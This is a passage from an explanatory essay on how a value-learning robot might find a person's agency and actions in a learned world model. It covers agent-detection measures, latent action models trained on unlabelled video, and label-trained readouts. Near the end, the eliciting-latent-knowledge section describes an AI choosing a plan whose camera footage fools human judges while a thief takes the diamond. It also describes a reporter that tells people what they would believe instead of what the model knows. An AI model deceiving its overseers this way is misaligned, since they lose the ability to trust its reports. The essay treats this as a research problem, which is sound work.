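But a pump with a moisture sensor and a fixed rule, "run only if the lentils are dry", would also pass this version of the test, because it stops when the lentils are already wet. We can distinguish it from a cook by changing something its rule doesn't cover. If the household switches to lentils that cook without soaking, a cook who reads the packet will stop pouring, while the pump will keep wetting dry lentils. A response to one changed consequence is therefore weak evidence of agency, and the robot should look for responses to many different changes.

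### Does a goal predict the behaviour better than a rule?

Instead of running experiments, the robot could compare explanations of what it has already seen. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a device by the outputs it gives for each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Let $M_d(y)$ be the probability of the observed behaviour $y$, averaged over possible devices, and let $M_g(y)$ be its probability averaged over possible goals. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

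$$P(\text{agent}\mid y)=\frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y)+M_d(y)}$$

Suppose the hand in the kitchen stays still on five evenings when the lentils have already soaked. The probability of this is $0.86^5\approx0.47$ for the cook and $0.5^5\approx0.03$ for the timer. If these were the only two hypotheses, the probability of an agent would be about 0.94. But the pump with the moisture sensor would be a strong third candidate, which these observations wouldn't rule out.

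Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared two explanations of its path. The triangle could be a device, whose next move depends on its last move and whatever is in front of it, or an agent, which heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation fit much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. The agent explanation still fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. This tolerance is useful because people can pursue a goal inefficiently, like a cook who goes back to the cupboard twice while making dinner.

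In another test, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turn towards another. The agent explanation fit this behaviour better than the alternative only when Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change along the way. A robot watching a cook would also need to allow for changing goals, since the cook might start making lentils and then decide to make toast instead.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that these worlds were very small and attempts experiments in more complex ones. Kenton and colleagues make the more basic objection that the method considers only what a system actually does. The rock in the pipe perfectly fits the goal of blocking water, so the method may classify it as an agent.

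MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They also object that Kenton and colleagues need somebody to mark by hand which variables are mechanisms. To calculate their score for a single decision, we take a utility function $U$ and predict that the system picks option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,E[U\mid d,s]}$$

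This is the rule for imperfect rationality that inverse reinforcement learning often uses. We then choose the $\beta$ that best predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$ and measure the improvement over random guessing among $n$ options:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\frac1n\right]$$

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a given goal. A mouse that sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A system scores zero for any goal its decisions can't affect, so a cook's movements would score zero for the goal of changing the weather.

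Suppose the lentils are already soaked on half of all evenings. The random timer scores zero for every utility function. The cook scores about 0.25 for a utility function that penalises needless soaking and is otherwise indifferent. But a timer that runs the tap every evening scores 0.69 for the goal "the water rises", because that goal perfectly predicts its behaviour. It scores higher than the cook, although it would keep running the tap if the house flooded. A system that always avoids a goal also scores as high as one that always pursues it, though MacDermott and colleagues describe a simple change that would make the score for avoidance negative.

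### Kosoy's measure and program length

The measure of goal-directedness that Kosoy suggested to Byrnes comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of computer programs. The 2022 post *Finding Goals in the World Model* tries to apply a measure of this kind to a learned model. It takes the measure from infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of how an AI could reason about a world it is part of.

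The measure asks how hard it would be to do as well by luck. Let $\xi$ be a distribution from which we draw random policies $\pi'$. The intelligence of a policy $\pi$ at pursuing the goal $U$ is

$$g(\pi\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[EU(\pi')\ge EU(\pi)\big]$$

A policy that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has intelligence $g = 10$ bits. If we draw random policies by writing programs with coin tosses, a program $\ell$ bits long comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so $g$ can't exceed the length of the shortest program that does as well as the policy.

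To infer the goal, the post combines this measure with a preference for simple goals:

$$P(U\mid\pi)\propto 2^{-K(U)}\times2^{\,g(\pi\mid U)}$$

$K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal. Suppose that "soft lentils" takes 20 bits to specify and the cook has 30 bits of intelligence at pursuing it. A second goal, "soft lentils, plus some water on the counter", fits the evening when the jug slipped. It takes 60 bits to specify, and the cook has 35 bits of intelligence at pursuing it. The weights are $2^{10}$ and $2^{-25}$, so the formula gives plain soft lentils $2^{35}$ times more weight, or about 34 billion times. The spill therefore counts as a lapse in skill, which is the result a value learner needs, although the numbers are invented and make it look easy to get.

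We can also explain any policy by saying that its goal is to do exactly what it does. The policy scores as highly intelligent at this goal, but the goal takes about as many bits to specify as the policy itself, which cancels this out and leaves the goal with a weight of about 1. A policy therefore looks like an agent's when some other goal has a weight well above 1, which happens when the goal is short but only a long program could achieve it as well as the policy does. The post's contributors expected the balance between simplicity and intelligence to need adjusting in practice.

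For this to work, the system has to find the cook's policy in its world model and be able to test other policies in its place. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a mathematical operation for the first step, called the "bridge transform". It turns an AI's beliefs into a list of the programs running in the world, and counts a program as running if a different output from that program would contradict what the AI knows. *Finding Goals in the World Model* has no equivalent for a neural network. It describes a toy implementation with very few possible policies and goals, and says it's unclear "even in principle" how to identify all the programs in a learned model.

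### A thermostat, a company, a chess program and a habit

The methods disagree about some familiar systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats, firms and trained policies that have stopped learning, and Orseau and colleagues discuss thermostats and game-playing programs. The other entries below come from applying the definitions.

| System | Responds to changed effects? | Agent or device? | MEG score | Kosoy's measure |
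|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, unless we count its designers | Very close | High for keeping the room at the set temperature | Low, since a very short program does as well |
| Company setting prices | Yes, if it learns of the change | Agent, if profit predicts its prices better than a simple rule | High for profit, under the same condition | High, if good prices are hard to find |
| Chess program that has stopped learning | No, unless we count its training | Agent | High for winning | High |
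| Cook who salts every pot from habit | Perhaps not tonight | Device | Zero for taste if half the pots are already salty | Low |

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what we count as part of the system. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of a trained policy together with its training. A chess program whose training has ended would keep trying to checkmate its opponent even if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game.

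Orseau and colleagues' comparison gives the opposite result for such programs. They discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves without search. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The short description is useful for predicting the network's next move, but it would be misleading in a test of whether the network adapts.

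The cook's habit of adding salt matters most to a value learner. On an evening when the stock is already salty, the cook adds salt anyway, so the habit fails the test of responding to its consequences. But a cook who keeps getting complaints may salt less over several months, and then the habit does respond. The robot therefore has to apply the test over a long enough period.

### Somebody still has to choose the variables

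The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* starts with a list of variables, and its labels depend on which variables are listed. Kenton and colleagues demonstrate this with a thermometer. If the list contains the designer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the readings a utility. It labels the thermometer a decision if we leave out only the blueprint, and a utility if we leave out only the correctness of the readings.

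Kenton and colleagues find each of these labels reasonable within its own frame, or choice of variables. That fits how people talk about design, but a value learner using the wrong frame could do real damage. If the kitchen model leaves out whether the lentils are soft, the algorithm will label the rising water as the cook's utility, and a helpful robot might then keep the bowl full all day. If the model instead leaves out the decision, the algorithm will label the water a decision, and the robot will also record a choice by the cook whenever the water rises for some other reason.

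The robot can reduce this problem by trying models with more variables. Adding softness to the model shows that the water is only a means, since the cook stops caring about the water once softness no longer depends on it. A label that stays the same after many such additions deserves more trust. But this works only if the world model has a reasonably separate variable for softness, and predictive learning doesn't guarantee one. A learned variable that mixes the cook's wishes with the brightness of the kitchen would also respond to the soaked lentils, because part of it tracks the wishes. It could therefore pass the timer test and still be a bad record of what the cook decided.

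Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and set every variable and its mechanism, and that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. Programmers can follow this advice when they draw a small graph by hand. In a learned model, two variables may easily overlap, as when one responds to "wet bowl" and the other to "lentils under water". The number of experiments is also a problem. A model with 1,000 ordinary variables has 2,000 once we add a mechanism variable for each. That makes about four million ordered pairs, and the experimenter may have to test each pair under many settings of the other variables. Faster methods of causal discovery exist, but they usually need further assumptions.

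### Experiments on people

The proof also requires experiments that nobody could carry out in a kitchen, such as making water harden the lentils or making the cook follow any decision rule the experimenter chooses. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easier to test than mice in one respect, because we can tell them what has changed. A robot could tell the cook, "These lentils don't need soaking", and watch what the cook does.

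This tests how the cook responds to what they believe. If the cook doesn't hear the robot, they will pour the water as usual and look like a timer. If the robot lies about the packet, the cook may stop pouring even though the lentils haven't changed. The robot therefore has to know whether the cook heard the message, which means tracking something about the cook's beliefs before it has confirmed that the cook is an agent.

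Many of the necessary changes happen in ordinary life, without an experimenter. Cooks run out of water, buy tinned lentils or find that somebody else has already started dinner. A robot that has watched thousands of households will have seen people respond to most of these. But such changes can coincide with others. If the lentils are usually already soaked when guests are coming, the guests, rather than the soaked lentils, might explain why the cook is doing something else. Kenton and colleagues assume experimental data throughout and leave purely observational data to future work.

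The robot could also run the experiments inside its own world model, by simulating the same kitchen with soaked lentils and checking what the model predicts the cook will do. This takes little effort and harms nobody, and it's probably the most practical version for a learned model. But the three kitchen networks showed that models with identical predictions about ordinary evenings can disagree about interventions. If the training footage included no soaked lentils, the model might predict that the cook will pour half the time, and the robot would then mistake a gap in the training data for a timer. The test's reliability therefore depends on how varied the training footage is.

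### Telling the cook from the other agents

Even a perfect agent detector would find too many agents. The kitchen might contain the cook, a child, a cat and a chess program on a tablet. The company that sold the robot is an agent too, since it sets prices and responds to the consequences. *Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts that its detector, the "Agentometer", would find chess programs and even evolution, which may have simpler goals than a person and score higher. A separate program would have to recognise the human "operator" among them, so finding a person's actions would depend on having a way to identify the person.

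Kosoy's PreDCA proposal (precursor detection, classification and assistance) narrows the search by considering only agents that helped cause the AI to exist. That would exclude the cat and probably the chess program. It would keep the robot's programmers and their employer, and it might exclude a cook who only bought the robot. The post claims only that this reduces the work left for the classifier, which seems right.

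A reader who commented on the post questioned whether this last step needs precise mathematics. If the designers had a working agent detector, they could look at which agent becomes active in the model while the AI is talking to the operator or watching them on camera. This is a sensible suggestion, and it would give a dedicated input channel a new use. The designers could use the keyboard just to find out which detected agent is typing, without having to treat the keystrokes as a complete record of what the person does. The same reader noted that an advanced AI might stop representing the operator as an agent, but the detector would then presumably fail too.

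People who want the same thing are hard to separate. Kenton and colleagues tried their algorithm on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot share a reward. The algorithm assigned all the decisions to a single agent, because it groups decisions by the utilities they serve. The kitchen robot could at least remove its own actions, since it has access to the motor commands it sent. It would have more trouble separating two housemates who both want dinner at seven. Treating them as one agent would be fine for some purposes, because their shared goal is the right one to help with, but it would be badly wrong once their preferences differed, for example over how much salt to add.

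### Learning from actions without looking for agents

Another participant in the 2021 discussion with Byrnes doubted that learning from other people requires modelling them as agents. On this view, somebody who imagines being in another person's place may just be activating related scenes and thoughts, some of which influence what they think next. Treating the other person as an agent would then be a simplification that has drawbacks and that the learner doesn't need.

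Simulations by Bautista, Uchiyama and colleagues, in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, offer some support. Their learner searches for rewards in an environment whose layout can change, either alone or while observing an expert. It becomes more likely to choose the actions it has observed, or raises its estimate of their value, without ever inferring what the expert believes or wants. These simple cues affect what the learner experiences next, and from that experience it can acquire higher-level knowledge that the expert already had.

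A robot might learn a good deal about cooking without solving the problem of agency. Helping the cook is harder, because when the usual method stops working, the robot would have to know what the cook was trying to achieve. The simulated learner is also given the expert's actions as data, whereas the kitchen robot sees only movements. If it copied them all, it would learn to knock the spoon off the counter as well as to pour the water.

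## Recovering actions from unlabelled video

Robotics researchers face a practical version of the kitchen robot's problem. The internet has a vast amount of video of people doing useful things, but almost none of it comes with a record of their actions. One substitute for that record is the latent action, a code learned from unlabelled video that summarises what changed between one frame and the next. Researchers hope that these codes will correspond to what somebody did. Their research is the closest existing experiment on finding actions in a learned, unlabelled model, although it usually involves a game character or a simulated robot rather than a person.

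### A small code for what changed

A latent action model consists of two networks. The first receives two successive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and computes a code $c_t$. The second receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame:

$$c_t=f(o_t,o_{t+1}),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=h(o_t,c_t)$$

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error $\|\hat o_{t+1}-o_{t+1}\|^2$. Researchers limit the code's size because otherwise the first network could copy the whole second frame into the code and the second network could copy it out. The second network already has the first frame, so the best use of a small code is to carry whatever the first frame doesn't determine. In a game where a character stands in a corridor and nothing else moves, the code only has to carry whether the player pressed left, right or nothing, which takes about 1.6 bits.

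Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, tried this on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels by program. They used about 8 million frames of expert play by trained programs, without the record of which buttons were pressed. Each code had eight symbols with 64 possible values each, or 48 bits in total. In most of the games, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the buttons. The match was looser in games where the screen scrolls, probably because a step to the right reveals new scenery that the code must also describe.

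The second network predicted frames much better when the codes weren't rounded to a fixed set of values, but the codes became less useful for learning to play. This supports the earlier argument that good prediction needn't produce a good record of actions.

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) used far more video, 30,000 hours of internet footage of platform games, and a far smaller set of codes, only eight (3 bits). A user can give the finished model a photograph or sketch, choose a code, and get the next frame of a playable game. The user doesn't know beforehand what a code will do, but its effect stays the same from one picture to the next, so Bruce and colleagues compare using the model to "learning the buttons on a new controller". They also trained a smaller version on robot videos, without using the recorded actions, and found codes that consistently moved the arm down, up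 or left.

### A few labels give the codes their meaning

Someone who tries all eight codes and notes what each one does supplies a grounding signal by hand. Schmidt and Jiang automated this step. They first trained a program to predict from a frame which code would describe the expert's next move. This program could imitate the expert, but only in codes, which the game doesn't accept as input. They then trained a decoder from codes to buttons, using a small set of frames for which they had the button presses.

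The imitator needed fewer than 256 labelled moves to match a program that had learned by trial and error for 4 million steps. More labels helped only up to a point, perhaps because the same code can correspond to different buttons in different situations. When the imitator could also practise in the game, it reached the expert's level within 4 million steps, while a program that started from scratch reached 44% of that level.

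Bruce and colleagues got a similar result on CoinRun, a game that their model had almost certainly never seen. With 200 labelled samples, their imitator solved as many levels as one given the expert's real actions. Their decoder used only the code, so with eight codes it amounts to a table with eight rows, and 200 labels provide an average of 25 examples per row. Training on unlabelled video had already sorted the moves into kinds, so the labels were needed only to name each kind. The designers of the kitchen robot would hope for this result if capable learners converge on human concepts.

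### What happens when other things move

Nearly all the movement in these videos is related to the player's actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a robot's gripper pushes a block while the camera pans and a windmill turns. Only the push is the robot's action, but a code that describes the camera and windmill can also help reproduce the clip. According to the paper, accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a code has captured an action.

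Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, using four simulated tasks: making a cheetah run, a two-legged walker run, a one-legged hopper hop and a humanoid walk. For each task they collected 5,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each from trained programs. They then played unrelated videos in the background, shook the camera and varied the body's colour. They gave the learner the true motor commands for between 2 and 128 of the recordings, at most about 2.5% of the data.

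They divided each method's score by that of an imitator that had the true commands for all 5,000 recordings. The distractions lowered this imitator's score too, slightly for the cheetah (from 840 points to 823) and considerably for the humanoid (from 601 to 428). Dividing by its score removes most of that effect and leaves the damage caused by bad codes.

The damage was severe. Schmidt and Jiang's method did worse than throwing away the unlabelled video and imitating the few labelled recordings. Nikulin and colleagues then made four changes to it:

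- The first network compared frames up to ten steps apart.
- The code grew from 128 numbers to 8,192.
- The second network predicted an internal summary of the next frame instead of every pixel.
- Training included randomly shifted, rotated and tilted versions of the frames.

With these changes, a linear readout could recover the true commands from the codes about eight times as accurately. But task performance at most doubled, which made it only slightly better than imitating the labelled recordings alone. A very large code helps the readout because it describes nearly everything that changed, including the effects of the commands. The imitator then has to predict all of these changes, even those in the background video.

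Using the same labels earlier helped most. While the networks were still learning the codes, Nikulin and colleagues also trained them to predict the true commands from the codes for the labelled recordings. This raised the average score about fourfold, to 0.44. With this early supervision, cutting the codes from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16%, compared with 63% without it.

In Genie, the labels served to name codes that already corresponded to actions. With distracting motion, the codes didn't correspond to actions well enough to name, so the labels had to influence what the networks learned. This suggests that the kitchen robot's designers may need labelled examples before they finish training the world model.

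An older and simpler method is to train a network on the labelled recordings to recognise the action between two frames, then use it to label everything else. This worked well without distractions, but when there were distractions, the network was less accurate on background videos it hadn't seen than the codes learned with early supervision. Those codes were learned from the whole unlabelled collection, which provided more variety.

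Two other findings are discouraging for learning from people. Nikulin and colleagues learned codes from three of the simulated bodies and took the labels from the fourth, which is roughly the position of a robot that watches people but has labels only for its own arm. Early supervision still helped, but the result was no better than imitating the labelled recordings from scratch. They also chose their settings by checking the codes against the true commands, and they know of no way to judge a code's quality without those commands. Locatello and colleagues had the same trouble identifying well-disentangled models.

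The distractions were artificial, and Nikulin and colleagues acknowledge that real video might need either less supervision or much more. Four simulated tasks are therefore not enough to establish the claim in their title, though the theory gives reasons to expect the same difficulty elsewhere.

### Why the largest change wins

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a version simple enough to solve exactly. Both networks are linear, and each frame is the previous frame plus two kinds of change:

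$$o_{t+1}=o_t+q_t+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the change that the agent's action causes and $\varepsilon_t$ is all other change. If neither depends on the current frame, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. A code of $d$ numbers keeps the $d$ directions with the most variation, whether or not the agent's actions caused that variation.

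Suppose the movement of the cook's hand changes the picture with a variance of 1, the camera's sway changes it with a variance of 4, and the code holds only one number. Encoding the sway leaves an error of 1, compared with 4 for encoding the hand movement, so training produces a code for the sway. A code with two numbers can hold both, but each number may mix hand movement with sway, just as a learned variable can mix the cook's wishes with the lighting.

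Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent whose actions had eight dimensions alongside other agents whose actions also had eight. The code captured the agent's actions first when the others' effects were half the size of the agent's, but it captured the others' actions first when their effects were twice the size, and no code size excluded them. Adding labels for 1% of the data during training solved the problem in this simulation. The proof that this works assumes that changes caused by the agent don't overlap in the picture with changes caused by anything else, which is false whenever the cook walks in front of a moving curtain.

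The analysis also found a problem unrelated to distractions. If an action is predictable from the first frame, the second network can predict its effect without the code, so the code need not include it. Suppose the cook, when holding a full jug over dry lentils, pours 99 times out of 100. Encoding whether the cook pours then takes only about 0.08 bits on average, while encoding a tap on a random timer takes a full bit every evening. The code would therefore use more of its capacity for the timer than for the cook, even though the cook's reliable response is better evidence of what they want.

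Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting data from agents that behave more randomly, which is sensible for training a robot arm. But if a cook poured at random, their actions would be easier to encode and would reveal little about their preferences.

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the linear case, choosing a better code size can't keep the background out of the code if the background changes in enough different ways. The second network has to draw the next background as well as the next position of the hand, and only the second frame contains that information. Every solution with the lowest possible error therefore puts some of the next background into the code.

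They checked this on real robot video, using pairs of recordings that showed the same movement, one with the original robot and one with a different robot drawn in its place. They computed a code from the original robot's first frame and the other robot's second frame, then used it to predict the next frame from the original robot's first frame. The prediction looked like the other robot, whereas a code for the movement alone would have produced the original robot one step later. On a standard measure of picture quality, the prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than normal as a picture of the original robot but only 1.9 decibels worse as a picture of the other. Nikulin and colleagues had seen no sign of such copying in their simulated tasks, so how often it happens may depend on the model and the video.

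### Substitutes for action labels

Nobody can go back and record the motor commands behind existing internet video, so researchers have looked for other grounding signals. Lee and colleagues explain what such a signal needs. Let $c$ and $\tilde c$ be the codes for the same movement seen against two different backgrounds, and let $W$ be a linear function trained to predict some target from the code, with average squared error $L$. If changing the background can change the target by at most $\eta$ (in squared distance), then

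$$E\,\|W(c-\tilde c)\|^2\le 6L+3\eta$$

A true action label is the same against any background, so $\eta$ is zero. If $W$ also predicts the labels accurately, the parts of the two codes that $W$ uses must nearly agree.

Lee and colleagues give optical flow as another suitable target. Optical flow is an estimate of how each point in the picture is moving, and existing software can compute it without labels. Changes in lighting should have little effect on it. But a curtain moving in a draught also produces optical flow, as does the whole room when the camera turns, so $\eta$ may be large in a kitchen.

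Another option is to add a second camera and have the model use a code computed from one camera's view to predict the next frame in the other's. This discourages the model from encoding anything that only one camera sees, such as the effect of that camera shaking, but doesn't stop it from encoding a cat that both can see. Starting with a vision network that is already less sensitive to backgrounds also helps. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a model that used such a network concentrated on the objects being handled, while one that used raw pixels often concentrated on the background.

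*Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against the need for action labels. It reports that a well-chosen vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, can make latent actions work despite distractions, raising success rates up to sixfold with no action labels while the codes are being learned. This refutes a literal reading of Nikulin and colleagues' title, but it doesn't remove the need for a grounding signal, because a vision-language model has learned from pictures paired with people's words. Nikulin and colleagues had suggested that supervision might take other forms, such as hand tracking.

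These methods also tend to need action labels at the last step. *Segment to Focus* (2026) aims to learn good codes despite distractions without any action labels, then uses a small labelled set to translate the codes into actions. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) tries to improve on the recorded behaviour by working entirely in codes, but also needs a small number of labels to turn the result into physical movement. According to *LAFP* (2026), studies consistently find that labelling around 10% of the data significantly improves imitation. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) addresses the separate mathematical question of when video alone could determine the codes.

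### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

A system can also learn from video without inferring action codes, then learn about actions separately. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict an internal summary of the missing parts instead of their pixels. This lets it ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

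The resulting model could fill in gaps in a video, but it had no input for an action, so it couldn't predict what would happen if a robot's arm moved left. Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a second network on top of it, using just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had operated by remote control. The first model had been trained on more than 16,000 hours of ordinary video for each hour of robot data.

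They call the robot video "unlabeled" because they didn't use any record of the task, the reward or whether the attempt succeeded. But they did use the arm's state in every frame, which consists of seven numbers for the position and orientation of the hand and the opening of the gripper. They treated the difference between the states in successive frames as the action, so every step had an action label that came from the arm's own sensors.

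The system plans from a picture of the goal. It tries many sequences of actions in the second network, picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to its summary of the goal, carries out the first action and plans again. The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. It moved the hand to within 4 cm of a target, and could pick up objects and put them somewhere else.

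This is good evidence that a model can learn most of what it needs about the physical world from video, and that connecting this knowledge to actions takes comparatively little data. But these were the robot's own actions, and the kitchen robot's designers need to find the cook's actions.

Assran and colleagues also tested the model on predicting people's next actions in a collection of kitchen videos. It scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right answer is among the top five guesses, 44% better than the previous best model. The researchers kept the model frozen and trained a small readout on people's labels, which supplied the names of the actions. The frozen model evidently contained a good deal of information about what people were about to do.

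### From a player's buttons to a cook's actions

One advantage of latent action models over Byrnes's numbered patterns is that the kitchen robot's designers can test the codes. The second network can turn any code into a picture, so the designers can give it a frame of the cook and a code, then look at the result. If the cook's hand goes down whenever they use code 5, they have learned something about that code without decoding the network.

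These methods may pick up more than the cook's actions. In Zhang and colleagues' equation, one agent's actions count as $q$ and everybody else's count as noise. If the robot films with a camera on its own head, its own movement counts as $q$ and the cook is part of the noise. Fixing the camera to a wall would help, but a single code could still combine the cook lowering the jug with the child turning round. Lee and colleagues' analysis also assumes that the agent and the background change independently, whereas a cook and a child respond to each other all the time.

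Even a code that described only the cook's body would mix deliberate actions with other movements. In the experiments, the "true action" is a button press or a motor command, which software had logged. Hand tracking could provide a similar target for a cook, and it would separate the hand from the curtain. But it would not distinguish a hand that accidentally knocks over a spoon from one that reaches for it. A stumble may even take up more of the code than a reach, because it is sudden, moves the whole body and is hard to predict from the previous frame.

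Each code also covers a very short period. Genie's video had ten frames a second, so ten hours of soaking would produce 360,000 codes, and no single code would mean "soak the lentils". Schmidt and Jiang point out that their codes describe an action's visible effects only when those effects appear. The decision to leave the lentils alone overnight would show up only as a long run of codes for "nothing changed".

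Latent actions might still be useful as input to the timer test, since the robot could check which codes become rarer when the lentils are already soaked. To test anything longer than a tenth of a second, the designers would first have to group the codes into whole events, such as filling the jug or draining the bowl. The experiments so far have mostly dealt with one short step at a time.

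## Training a readout from labelled examples, language or interpretability

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody has deciphered. We can't use the information in it. Then somebody finds a short text written in both Linear A and English. If that text is enough to translate the language, we can read the whole encyclopaedia.

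The kitchen robot's world model is like the encyclopaedia, and clips that people have labelled "deliberate" or "not deliberate" could serve as the bilingual text. The designers would run the clips through the model and look for an internal pattern that matches the labels.

Armstrong also considers a book of random symbols with as much information, in the technical sense, as the encyclopaedia. Any text that "translated" this book into facts about the world would have to contain those facts itself, so it would be enormous. The short text makes the encyclopaedia readable only because the writer and the readers know the same world. Similarly, a few labels will be enough only if the robot's model already tracks something close to deliberate action. If nothing in its training led the model to distinguish a tossed spoon from a dropped one, the labels will have to teach it the difference.

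Even before it is translated, the encyclopaedia contains clues to what its words mean. Suppose "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and "snark" probably means "fur". If snark nearly always accompanies gavagai, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit". Similarly, once the robot's designers have found a variable for "the person is asleep", they could be suspicious of any candidate for "deliberate action" that is often active at the same time.

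### How few labels might be enough

A readout is a small function trained on labelled examples to report something from a model's internal state. To train one, the designers keep the world model fixed and play it the clips. For clip $i$ they record the model's internal state $z_i$, which is a long list of numbers, and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for "deliberate" and 0 otherwise. A simple readout multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

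$$P(y_i=1\mid z_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z_i+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the readout gives high probabilities to the labels that people chose.

The number of labels needed depends on how simply the model represents the distinction. Suppose the designers have $N$ candidate readouts, at least one of which is always right. They label $m$ randomly chosen clips and pick any candidate that fits them all. A standard result in learning theory guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that this candidate will be wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of similar clips, provided that

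$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

If "deliberate" is one of a million yes/no variables in the model, 337 labelled clips give 95% confidence that the readout's error rate is at most 5%. If it is some yes/no combination of three of those variables, there are about $4\times10^{19}$ candidates, but 964 clips give the same guarantee. A concept spread across thousands of variables could require far more.

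These numbers are encouraging, and they are consistent with Genie, where 200 labelled samples were enough to name codes that already corresponded to actions. But the guarantee covers only clips drawn from the same source as the labelled ones, and it assumes that the labels are correct. If all 337 clips show one cook in one bright kitchen, the guarantee does not apply to clips of another cook.

### Faces, hands and the labeller's opinion

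A readout can fit the labels by detecting something that merely tends to accompany deliberate action. People usually look at what they're reaching for, so the readout might learn to detect a face turned towards an object. If the cook is looking at the object in 90% of the deliberate clips and 10% of the accidental ones, this readout will be right 90% of the time. But it will fail when the cook salts a pot while talking to somebody at the door. A readout that learned to detect smooth hand movements would make similar mistakes.

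The designers can make these shortcuts less useful by choosing clips that break the pattern. They could film people tossing spoons without looking, and include accidents where somebody was looking at the spoon. The accidents would be harder to collect, because a staged accident is a deliberate action.

Better clips are less help if the readout learns to predict what a labeller would say. Suppose the cook resents a housemate and pretends to slip while tipping salt into the housemate's soup. Earlier footage showed the cook practising the slip, so the robot's model predicted it. A labeller who sees only the clip writes "accident". The designers want a readout that uses the model's knowledge of the practice session, but a readout that predicts the labeller would say "accident" as well. (It would also copy any tendency to call harmful side effects intentional.)

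### Direct translators and human simulators

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyse this failure using an imagined vault that protects a diamond. An AI considers many plans for operating the vault and predicts what a camera will show after each one. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good. In one such plan, a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it in place. The AI must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video. The designers therefore train a "reporter", a readout that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

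To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the human each reason with a Bayesian network. The human's network has a variable for where the diamond is, while the AI's might have one for what is at each point in space. Let $z$ be the state of the AI's variables and $v$ the predicted video. In simplified notation, two possible reporters are

$$R_{\text{translator}}=q(t(z)),\qquad R_{\text{simulator}}=q(h(v))$$

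Here $t$ translates the AI's variables into the human's, $h$ is what the human would infer from the video, and $q$ answers the question. The "direct translator" therefore reports what the AI's model represents, while the "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching it.

The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. If people are right in all of these cases, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same training error, and adding more cases of this kind wouldn't distinguish them. The reporters differ when the video would fool a person, but the designers have no reliable label for those cases.

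Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If labellers misjudge 100 of 10,000 clips in a predictable way, the simulator can match every label, while the translator will disagree with the 100 mistaken ones, so training will tend to favour the simulator.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The kitchen robot's designers also have to learn such a mapping.

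### Ways to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work in the worst case. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject the method. This standard makes sense if people may get only one chance with a very capable system, but we can't learn from a counterexample how often a method would fail in practice.

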